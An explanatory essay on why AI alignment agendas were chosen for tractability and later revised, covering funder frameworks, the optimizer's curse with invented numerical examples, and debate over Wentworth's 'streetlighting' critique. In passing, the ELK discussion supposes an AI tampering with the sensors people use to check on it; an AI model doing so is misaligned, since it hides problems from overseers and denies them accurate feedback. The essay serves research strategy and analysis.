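# How tractability shaped the choice of AI alignment agendas, and how their promise was later revised

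## What does it mean to pick an alignment agenda because it looks tractable?

AI alignment is research aimed at making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

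Researchers still disagree about what alignment means. The common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists can't yet say what goals today's systems have, if they have any, so according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), much current research aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that the word covers: AI that reliably carries out the tasks people give it, AI whose use doesn't make society worse, and advanced AI that doesn't pursue harmful ends of its own and take over. Work that serves one ideal can hurt another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable, but people who worry about takeover may object because a more reliable model is also more competent.

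An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme with a stated route to making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. It is broader than a single paper and much narrower than the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the research group Arb, lists dozens. One of them, *Heuristic explanations*, has between one and ten full-time staff. These researchers want formal explanations of a neural network that predict its outputs at least as accurately as sampling, which means running the network many times and looking at the results. If they succeed for the properties that matter to safety, developers could certify a system's behaviour even in the worst case.

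Nobody knew at the outset how hard alignment would be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) put the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere from very easy to impossible, and added that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. An encouraging experiment on today's models may therefore be weak evidence about how to make those systems safe.

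It is generally hard to estimate how much effort a research problem will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but possible to cost, with building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, where even the order of magnitude of the effort is unclear. People solve a research problem only once, so they have no set of similar finished projects to base an estimate on. Early progress doesn't help much either, because nearly all the difficulty may lie in one sub-question, and a team that has answered the others may be hardly any closer to a solution.

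### Tractability as a reason to choose

Tractability is how much progress we can expect from a given amount of work on a problem. Research funders usually weigh it alongside importance and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, explained these criteria in an older statement, *Cause Selection*. Importance meant how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and neglectedness meant how little attention it gets from others. For tractability, the funder looked for clear ways its money could contribute to significant progress.

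The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours made these into quantities, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, so that they multiply:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

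The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Because they are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them can give a problem a low overall score even if it does well on the other two. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. It lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve.

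A made-up example shows why tractability belongs in the product. Problems A and B each have 100 researchers. Solving A would be worth 1,000 units of good, and solving B would be worth 200. Doubling the number of researchers would solve 1% of A or 10% of B. The extra 100 researchers would therefore produce 10 units of good on A or 20 on B, so B is the better choice even though it is only a fifth as important. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes the biologist Peter Medawar on this general attitude: "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve."

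The trouble is the word "think". If doubling the effort would really solve 4% of B, the gain is 8 units and A was the better choice all along. The ranking turned on the number that the researchers knew least about. 80,000 Hours calls this factor typically the hardest of the three to score, since it means anticipating the future where the others mostly measure the present. (Picking the highest of several shaky estimates also brings a statistical penalty, the optimizer's curse, even when no single estimate is biased.)

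Tractability may vary less than people suppose. 80,000 Hours' tractability scale spans a factor of 10,000, while *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts the practical spread at two or three orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's model for problems of unknown difficulty also suggests a narrower spread. It assumes that work on a problem achieves nothing until total effort passes some threshold, and then succeeds. Someone who doesn't know the threshold spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude where it might lie, which makes every doubling of effort equally likely to be the one that succeeds. A doubling has a 15% chance of success if the plausible range covers two orders of magnitude and a 5% chance if it covers six, so even much greater uncertainty about the threshold reduces tractability only threefold. The result holds only once effort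 is inside the plausible range, and the model assumes that a solution exists. Still, believing that one agenda is a thousand times more tractable than another requires more evidence than a hunch.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *Strategic Cause Selection* that it gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years and importance significantly more, because it found tractability hard to judge over the medium term. Its example is the movement to allow more housing in American cities, which it backed early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. It still considers tractability, and on the same page it defends a fund against lead poisoning partly by pointing to proven remedies. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric.

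Funders built this framework to compare whole causes. *Evaluation Frameworks* objects that people generally choose between interventions, and an alignment agenda is much more like an intervention. It is one method, and it can fail on a problem that another method would solve. We therefore need to track the agenda's promise over time, meaning the estimate, at a given date, of how much it will contribute to its stated goal.

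### Three claims that need separating

The complaint that alignment researchers went for the easy agendas and were then let down contains three claims:

1. Researchers adopted the agenda because it looked easiest to make progress on.
2. Adopting it was a mistake, given what they could have known at the time.
3. Its promise later fell.

A team can choose an agenda because it looks tractable, choose badly, or end up disappointed, and any one of these can be true without the other two. A team might take up a method purely because a prototype already works, and the method might then do everything the team hoped. The team chose it for its tractability, but the choice was neither mistaken nor disappointing. Another team might pick the most ambitious problem available, skip a quick test that would probably have exposed a fatal flaw, and get lucky. That was a bad decision, even though tractability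 played no part in it and the work never came to look less promising.

The most important case is when an agenda becomes less promising even though nobody made a mistake, and Cotton-Barratt's model shows how ordinary this is. In that model, if the work needed for success lies between $x$ and $y$, the chance of success by the time a team has spent $z$ is $\log(z/x)/\log(y/x)$. Suppose an agenda will need between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Its chance of success within 1,000 researcher-years is then 75%. But half the time, the team will have spent 100 researcher-years without success. The remaining range is then 100 to 10,000, so the chance of success by the 1,000 mark drops to 50%. The drop is the same whether the team chose the agenda for its ease or for its importance.

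In the other half of cases the team succeeds and the estimate rises to 100%, so the average is still the original 75%. A fall in the estimate for one agenda is therefore weak evidence about how people chose it. If estimates fell on average across many agendas, including the successful ones, that would suggest the first estimates were too high.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of why founders chose an agenda is what they wrote when they started. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on alignment around 2003, left an unusually clear record. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* presents its topics as ones MIRI believed were "tractable, uncrowded, focused". By MIRI's account, it first asked what it would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with lots of computing power and very simple goals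 to instil. It then selected the problems on which it could make headway. MIRI therefore required its problems to be tractable, which is a much weaker claim than that it chose them because they looked easiest. The stronger claim would need evidence that a founder compared the agenda with alternatives and preferred it for its ease.

Even reasons from the time need some discounting. A funder that lists tractability among its criteria gives every applicant a motive to profess it.

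Reasons that people reconstruct afterwards are even weaker evidence, because the writer knows how things turned out and can hardly help remembering the considerations that fit. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee, speaking personally, said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" but produced essentially nothing. This may well be true, and if so, the work lost its promise even though choosing it was not a mistake. But this is an insider's judgment, made years later in a thread about whether to give the organisation money. A memo from 2020 that set out the odds and the alternatives would be much stronger evidence.

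A critic who calls the choice a mistake also needs such a memo, because a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. The critic has to point to information that was available at the time and to a better option that the researchers passed over. Dated forecasts help most because they record what people expected before they knew the result.

A fall in promise is the easiest of the three to document. The date given in a forecast can pass without the forecast coming true. Researchers can also compare a method with a baseline, the simplest existing method it has to beat, such as sampling in the case of heuristic explanations. Organisations also move staff and rewrite priorities, although activity is a poor measure of promise. The *Shallow review* counts 44 outputs for sparse coding in 2025 and six for debate, which shows where people were working but not how well the work went. The counts are also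 rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a member of one group they covered complained that the titles listed for its work were invented.

### Four kinds of revision

A revision is a documented change in how promising an agenda seems to its own researchers, its funders or informed outsiders. Revisions can be upward or downward. Downward revisions come in four kinds, with quite different implications for the method.

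- A proof or an experiment tells against the method. This is the most direct kind, though it reaches only as far as the proof's assumptions or the experiment's conditions.
- The researchers adopt a narrower goal. In what the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls pragmatic interpretability, people apply lightweight tools to concrete safety problems and give up on completely reverse-engineering a model. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly drawn problems tend to score better than broad ones, so an agenda can come to look more tractable while contributing less to its original aim.
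- Effort shifts to something that looks better. MIRI (2024) recalls that in December 2020 it judged the research push it had begun in 2017 to have "largely failed", and explains why it later put policy and communications first. Its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had declined, and its hope in public outreach had risen. Only the first of those reasons counts against the research.
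- An organisation ends its support. Coefficient Giving reviews its funds periodically and may wind one down because other donors have crowded in, or because it has found a better use for the money. A closure therefore needs a stated reason before it counts as a verdict on the method.

### The four cases

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, which researchers hoped would let people supervise AI work too complex for them to judge unaided. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get a model to report what it knows even where people could not detect a false report. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that represent a model's internal activity using a few features from a large learned list, and researchers hoped these features would let them read what the model was computing. The last case, OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan, was a company programme to solve,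 within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people.

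## Why should the agenda that looks easiest be expected to disappoint?

Suppose a team estimates how much work each of several agendas would take, without leaning towards optimism, and then picks the one that looks easiest. On average, the chosen agenda will still take more work than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for choices in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They also argued that their own field, decision analysis, hadn't properly appreciated the problem, even though it ranks options by their estimates. So when a chosen agenda loses promise, we need to know how much of the loss was to be expected from the way it was chosen.

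### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero. Smith and Winkler assume that every option has an unbiased estimate and that the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate.

The proof is short. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is really the best. The decision-maker picks $k$ because $V_k \geq V_m$. But $m$ is really the best, so $\mu_k \leq \mu_m$. Together these give

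$$\mu_k - V_k \leq \mu_m - V_m$$

The left side is the surprise, which is the chosen option's actual value minus its estimated value. The right side is the estimation error for the option that was actually best. Which option that is was settled before anyone made estimates, so its error averages zero, and the surprise must average zero or less. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 explainer, adds that the average surprise is negative if there is any chance of picking a wrong option, and zero otherwise.

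An option can have a high estimate because it is good or because the estimate happens to be too high. Picking the option with the highest estimate selects for both, but the error doesn't carry over into the actual result.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

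Equal options are an extreme case, because only luck determines which one looks best. The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they explained that a simulation error had made the effect look too small. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is still substantial, at 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

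### An invented example with ten agendas

Researchers who choose by tractability want the least work, so they pick the agenda with the lowest estimate instead of the highest. By the same reasoning, that estimate tends to be too low.

Economists noticed this version decades ago. In *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, Quirk and Terasawa (1986) asked why private first-of-a-kind construction projects ran over budget almost as badly as defence contracts. They showed that this can happen even when cost estimates are unbiased, because companies drop the projects that look expensive and build the ones most likely to overrun. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the bias is larger for riskier projects. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) had software professionals estimate and then complete tasks,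 and found that selecting low estimates could explain much of the overrun. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this but had other possible explanations.

In an invented example, ten alignment agendas have true difficulties, in researcher-years, whose base-10 logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A typical agenda therefore takes 1,000 researcher-years, and about two thirds take between 100 and 10,000. Estimates of their difficulty are unbiased on the same logarithmic scale, but the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate ten times too high or too low is not unusual.

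The estimates vary more than the true difficulties because they also contain errors. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$. The lowest of ten draws falls on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages $3 - 1.54 \times 1.41 \approx 0.82$, which corresponds to $10^{0.82} \approx 7$ researcher-years. True differences and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the lowest estimate's distance below the mean comes from error. The true difficulty of the chosen agenda therefore averages about 1.91, which corresponds to 82 researcher-years.

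| | Average log10 | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.82 | 7 |
| True difficulty of the agenda with that estimate | 1.91 | 82 |
| True difficulty of the easiest agenda | 1.46 | 29 |
| True difficulty of a typical agenda | 3.00 | 1,000 |

The team plans for 7 researcher-years and needs 82, about twelve times as many. (Both figures are averaged on a log scale, so they describe a typical case.) Nobody was biased, and the only mistake was taking the lowest estimate at face value.

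But the chosen agenda is also about twelve times easier than a typical one. A team that picked at random would have faced 1,000 researcher-years of work, so the choice was still good even though the result is disappointing. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) notes that, despite the name, the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of how well they will turn out is too optimistic. Gelman reached much the same result independently with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, for a plan that contains many two-way choices. If planners take the better-looking option at every branch and then average those estimates to value the whole plan, they overvalue it. The errors don't cancel over many choices, because each choice favours errors in the same direction.

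Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the disappointment from the loss caused by choosing wrongly. They study companies that test several versions of something and adopt the winner. The winner may fall short of its own estimate, and it may also fall short of the version that was truly best. They call the second shortfall regret. In the invented example, the chosen agenda takes 82 researcher-years and the easiest would have taken 29, so the regret is a factor of about three, while the overrun is twelvefold. Judging the choice by the overrun would make it look four times worse than it was.

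Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested selection with more realistic numbers, using 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 schemes with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, costs and benefits each turned out about 15% worse than forecast. When it was 50%, each was about 30% worse. Even so, the chosen schemes were far better than a random selection.

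They also proved that a stricter selection threshold raises both the average quality of the chosen projects and the average disappointment. A funder who becomes choosier about agendas should therefore expect both effects.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the decision-maker would have believed about such an option before seeing the estimate. The effect is shrinkage: the estimate moves towards the average for its class, and it moves further if it is noisier. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the formula is

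$$\text{adjusted estimate} = \text{average} + \alpha\,(\text{estimate} - \text{average}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\text{error variance}}{\text{true variance}}}$$

In the invented example, both variances are 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. The lowest estimate, 0.82, moves halfway back towards 3 and becomes 1.91. The team would then forecast 82 researcher-years, and its forecast would be right on average.

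It would also pick the same agenda as before, because shrinkage moves equally noisy estimates by the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, under the same prior, a speculative agenda might have an estimate of 1 (10 researcher-years) and an error with a standard deviation of 2, while a well-studied agenda has an estimate of 2 (100 researcher-years) and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

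- For the speculative agenda, $\alpha = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$, and the adjusted estimate is $3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 2.6$, about 400 researcher-years.
- For the well-studied agenda, $\alpha = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, and the adjusted estimate is $3 - 0.8 \times 1 = 2.2$, about 160 researcher-years.

The agenda that looked ten times harder is now the better choice. Gelman's reassurance therefore doesn't always hold. When the noise differs between options, trusting the raw ranking can lead to a worse choice as well as a worse forecast.

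*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates an evaluator ranking 30 charities. The true effects of all 30 come from the same distribution, but the estimates for 15 speculative charities have errors four times as large as those for the other 15. An evaluator who picks the highest raw estimate chooses a speculative charity 93% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities. If the evaluator first shrinks the estimates to account for their error, they mostly pick well-studied charities, and choose correctly between the best-looking charity of each kind about 75% of the time.

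This doesn't mean that speculative work is worse. The simulation assumes that the speculative charities vary no more than the others, and titotal stresses that only the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true values matters. If speculative agendas had twice the error but also varied twice as much in their true difficulty, their estimates should be shrunk by the same proportion as the rest. Still, a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that unequal reliability could make people who compare causes predictably pick the wrong one, since the value of AI safety research is so much less certain than the short-term benefit of giving cash to poor people. Alignment agendas also differ in reliability, since one may have years of experiments behind it and another a single promising prototype.

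A reader of Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, asked why the curse doesn't return when we pick the best of the shrunken estimates. The explainer's answer is that each adjusted estimate is already the average true value given everything the decision-maker has seen. Noticing that one is the highest adds no information, so it needs no further correction. On average, the adjusted estimates also lead to choices at least as good as the raw ones do. Both results depend on using the right prior.

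Another remedy, which doesn't need a prior, is to make two independent estimates of every option, use one set to choose, and take the forecast from the other. The second estimate doesn't include the luck that helped an option win, so the forecast is unbiased. The drawback is that the choice uses only part of the evidence. Bastani et al. (2026) warn in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that researchers who use the same model to choose a policy and evaluate it often predict large improvements where none exist, and that many published papers offer plausible-sounding justifications for using one model for both. An alignment team would make the same mistake if it took up an agenda because of one encouraging pilot and then cited that pilot as its forecast of how the agenda will go.

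Berman and colleagues found no correction that is best in every case. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed a lot. When the options were nearly equal, splitting the data worked better, with one part used to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. The uncorrected estimates did well at the narrower task of picking the right option.

### What should happen to the rejected agendas

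If selection causes the disappointment, the agendas a team turned down should prove easier than estimated. The errors of all ten estimates average zero. The chosen agenda's estimate is on average 1.09 too low, so the other nine must together be 1.09 too high, or about 0.12 each. On the ordinary scale, each rejected agenda should prove about 1.3 times easier than its estimate.

This prediction would be very useful if anyone could test it, but a factor of 1.3 is hard to detect when estimates are routinely wrong by a factor of ten. In the invented example, someone would have to carry through about 250 rejected agendas before the average was two standard errors from zero, compared with only three chosen agendas.

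Groups don't carry out the agendas they reject, and as Eliasson and Fosgerau note, decision-makers never learn the true payoff of projects they don't build. They add that most ideas are dropped at an early, informal stage, before anyone publishes an estimate, so even a list of the rejected options would be incomplete. Occasionally another group takes up an agenda that the first one turned down, but its results would be weaker evidence than they seem, because the second group probably chose the agenda based on a favourable estimate of its own.

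### Three effects that look similar

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. It makes estimates too low before anyone chooses between them. In slides on cost estimation, Jørgensen lists wishful thinking and the illusion of control as causes of low estimates, separately from selection and deliberate lowballing.

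These causes can combine. If every estimate in the invented example were also three times too low because of wishful thinking, the chosen agenda would overrun by a factor of about 37 instead of twelve. The rejected agendas would overrun too, by a factor of a little over two, whereas under selection alone they would come in slightly under their estimates. So we could in principle distinguish general optimism from selection if we knew how the rejected agendas would have turned out, but not from the chosen ones alone. Eliasson and Fosgerau make this argument against the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who concluded from the persistent overruns of transport projects that their promoters had misled the public. They accept that some promoters do mislead, but show that selection could produce overruns as large as those observed.

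In an auction, the winner's curse comes from selecting among people. Many bidders estimate the value of the same object, and whoever overestimates it most tends to win and overpay. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which people bid on jars without knowing that each was worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Something similar could happen in research, alongside the optimizer's curse. If twenty people consider an idea and one of them founds an agenda on it, the founder is probably among those who rated it highest.

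Regression to the mean is the most general of the three. Extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, whether or not anyone makes a decision, so the agendas that looked hardest would also look easier when examined again. The optimizer's curse is the disappointment that regression to the mean causes when someone plans around the first measurement.

As titotal points out, follow-up work already pulls the best-looking estimates back towards the average, so the estimate for an agenda that has survived several rounds of scrutiny needs less shrinkage than the estimate for a new one. GiveWell, which ranks charities, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment. In titotal's view, adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would correct for the same luck twice. But titotal doubts that this scrutiny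 is enough, because GiveWell examines each charity separately and may still favour the less certain ones when it compares them.

### How large is the effect in practice?

The twelvefold overrun depends on assumptions that nobody can check for real agendas. One is that the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler show why this matters with two equally good options, each equally likely to look better or worse than it is by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good, and the decision-maker picks one that does. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average.

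Alignment agendas share many assumptions, for example about how developers will build future AI systems. If half of the error variance in the invented example came from such shared mistakes, selection would cause an overrun of about fourfold instead of twelvefold. The shared mistakes could still make every agenda far harder than expected, but that would not result from how the team chose.

The overrun also depends on how much true difficulty varies. One reply to *The best cause will disappoint you* argued that causes differ so much in their impact that the curse is a minor problem next to other errors of reasoning. More variation does reduce the overrun. If the standard deviation of true difficulty were 2 instead of 1, the best agendas would stand out more clearly from the noise, and the overrun would fall to about five times. But if problems differ little in tractability, the overrun grows.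 With a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly all true difficulties lie within a hundredfold range, and the overrun is about 24 times.

Heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, complicate this further. According to titotal, heavy-tailed errors make the curse worse, because hugely overestimated options fill the top of the ranking. Heavy-tailed true values make it milder, because an exceptional option can be so far ahead that ordinary errors don't hide it. Research may well have both, in which case the net effect is unclear.

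The hardest problem is choosing the prior. Someone looking at the ten estimates in the example would see a standard deviation of about 1.4, but couldn't tell how much of it came from real differences and how much from error. The chosen agenda wouldn't overrun if the differences were all real, but it would overrun by a factor of about 150 if they were all error, because every agenda would then take 1,000 researcher-years. Good records of past estimates and outcomes would narrow this range, but titotal observes that such records mostly exist in areas where the uncertainty was already small.

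Statisticians have partial answers. Smith and Winkler suggest shrinking towards a mixture of the prior average and the average of the estimates, so that a poor prior does less damage. Another reply recommended the Tweedie correction, which works out the shrinkage from the overall shape of the observed estimates. It still requires knowing the size of the errors, and it needs many more than ten estimates to work well. According to the 2019 explainer, people who know little about the true values usually adopt a prior that is too broad, so they shrink too little and some disappointment remains.

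Others would rather not do the calculation at all. Several people in the same discussion recalled a 2011 post in which GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepted the need for a prior but argued that an explicit formula can rarely make the adjustment well, and that most attempts that look very conservative still adjust far too little. Karnofsky later recommended "cluster thinking", in which a decision-maker consults several rough perspectives and doesn't allow an uncertain one to dominate. A commenter preferred this to formal shrinkage because successful forecasters combine several models. Another replied that the forecasting evidence supports averaging predictions, whereas Karnofsky's proposal is about weighing decisions. If we average the predictions and pick the option with the highest expected value, an extreme model can still dominate the result. The reply seems right, which leaves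 cluster thinking as a sensible habit with little direct evidence for it.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote in the same thread that the curse is an issue for that funder too, and one of many reasons to spread money across different worldviews. In the invented example, backing the three lowest estimates instead of only the lowest would cut the typical overrun from twelve times to about six. But the typical agenda backed would take around 180 researcher-years instead of 82, because the second and third choices are actually harder on average. That example assumes equally noisy estimates. The case for diversification is stronger when some estimates are much less reliable than the rest and the funder can't tell which.

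## Do alignment researchers favour easy problems over important ones?

The optimizer's curse can explain disappointing agendas through noisy estimates alone. Some critics offer a harsher explanation, that researchers work on a problem because it is easy to work on, when the problem that matters lies elsewhere. They call this streetlighting, after an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

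The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field works on easy problems and neglects the bottleneck problems, which people must solve for advanced AI to be safe, whatever else they solve. He thinks this is the strategy that succeeds in AI safety, and most of the post is about how a field full of well-meaning people could end up this way.

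### How easy work could take over a field

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of results. Bob spends his months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. He is rewarded for making visible progress on something, because it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

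An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field and split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, half of the people on the hard problem leave it, compared with a tenth of those on the easy one. After five years, about 30 people remain on the easy problem and one or two on the hard one, so the easy problem has 95% of the field even though nobody preferred it at the start. The make-up of a field is therefore poor evidence of why its members chose their agendas. It is also poor evidence that they are working on the wrong thing, because the result would be the same if the easy problem were the important one, which Wentworth explicitly says is possible.

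AI companies are a special case of the same process. Wentworth describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy, either for political cover or out of honest concern mixed with wishful thinking. One adviser says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has a theory that, read loosely, allows that racing is sometimes good. The executive adopts the second theory, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than that adviser's own view. Wentworth calls the three characters Sam, Eliezer and Paul, the first names of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on scalable oversight. The point about companies is the least disputed part of the argument. Even a reviewer who gave the post a negative score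 agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

Selection of this kind takes time, and Wentworth thinks newcomers drift towards easy problems before it has an effect. Carol, a third invented researcher, is also interested in ELK. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, in which case they might never detect the problem and would have no accurate feedback for fixing it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she sees nowhere to start and flinches away to something easier.

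She finds her reasons afterwards. She might add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it. She might say that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that her work is only meant for near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether the work helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

Nothing Carol says could count against this account, because Wentworth treats any reason she gives as a rationalisation and adds that someone argued out of one will find another. But each of these reasons could be right, and a researcher who flinched might still have picked a good plan. For example, getting AI to do much of the alignment research was central to OpenAI's superalignment plan, and whether that was sensible depends on what such an AI could do and whether people could check its work.

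### What the argument takes for granted

Wentworth's post largely assumes that most alignment research is streetlighting, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. For arguments that it is, the post refers readers to Wentworth's series *Why Not Just…* and to a 2022 post by Nate Soares of MIRI on how various plans miss the hard parts of the alignment challenge. The whole argument depends on this assumption, because if a plan does address a hard part, or helps someone else address it, then Bob is doing useful work that he is good at.

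In the discussion below the post, Wentworth gave a test for telling the difference. Solving the rest of the alignment problem will change many things in ways nobody can predict yet, so a piece of work should be general enough to stay relevant after those changes. The researcher Leo Gao proposed four lines of work that might pass:

- building models with deliberate flaws, to see how little it takes to produce deception
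- studying why neural networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others
- training reward models that still give sensible scores when another model optimises hard against them
- scalable oversight, including repairs to debate.

Wentworth replied that all four were basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, apart from one strand of theory about how networks learn. He said this held even if they were used indirectly, to supervise AI that does alignment research.

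Wentworth was much kinder to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. In this critique, debate is the easy problem that attracts people who want results, ELK is the hard problem that they leave, and interpretability, which includes sparse autoencoders, is a reasonable approach that will probably take too long. If ELK also lost promise, streetlighting can't be the explanation, since Wentworth uses ELK as an example of a hard problem.

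Debate also fits the argument poorly. If tangible results keep an agenda going, debate should have plenty of them, but in Arb's rough counts for 2025 it had far fewer outputs than sparse coding. That is only one year, but it doesn't suggest that debate was an obvious choice for quick publications. One commenter rejected both halves of the comparison. A proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but the theoretical objections to ELK and debate don't do that, and a messy combination of methods might still work despite them. If so, Alice may have stopped at the first obstacle and wrongly concluded that she had no way to make progress.

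### When easy work is the right choice

A reviewer of Wentworth's post wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, while accepting that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. The disagreement depends on how much the easier problems contribute to safe AI. Suppose a year's work would solve 5% of an easy problem or 0.1% of a bottleneck problem. The easy problem is then the better choice if solving 1% of it does more than a fiftieth as much good as solving 1% of the bottleneck. That condition isn't demanding, but a problem that contributes nothing towards safe AI fails it, however easy the problem is.

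Wentworth thinks the contribution is close to zero, and the critics think it is modest but real, so they mainly disagree about importance, although they argue in terms of tractability.

Gao's main objection was that Wentworth commits a nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting a partial solution because it isn't a complete one. Gao drew a comparison with the history of machine learning, in which many language and vision specialists said for years that neural networks only matched surface patterns and that making them bigger was no progress towards real intelligence. They were partly right, since even fairly recent networks struggled with reasoning that people find easy, but they were wrong to conclude from this that there had been no progress. Gao argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like a direct attack on it.

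Gao also pointed out that most work in any field is poor, often for predictable reasons such as bad incentives. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building human-level AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Pointing to bad alignment work and the incentives behind it therefore doesn't show that the field has no good work.

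Wentworth accepted this but said that alignment has a different problem, because the work that attracts the most attention and imitators is itself poor. Gao answered that the same used to be true of AI capabilities. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the company's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size.

The comparison shows that clever people can watch a method succeed and still dismiss it as superficial, but not which alignment method, if any, is in the position GPT-2 was in. Machine learning researchers could also settle the question fairly cheaply by training a bigger model and seeing what it could do. But nobody can yet test an alignment method on AI far beyond human ability, so a method that leads nowhere could stay popular for much longer.

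One commenter who shares many of Wentworth's worries conceded even more to the other side. They thought that solving the easiest problems first and building on the results is a fairly good way for a young science to proceed, and that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems this way. But they expected it to take far too long, because alignment has a deadline and may also need ideas about how minds work that nobody has had yet. On this view, easy work would be fine if AI progress were slow, and the argument is about how much time is left.

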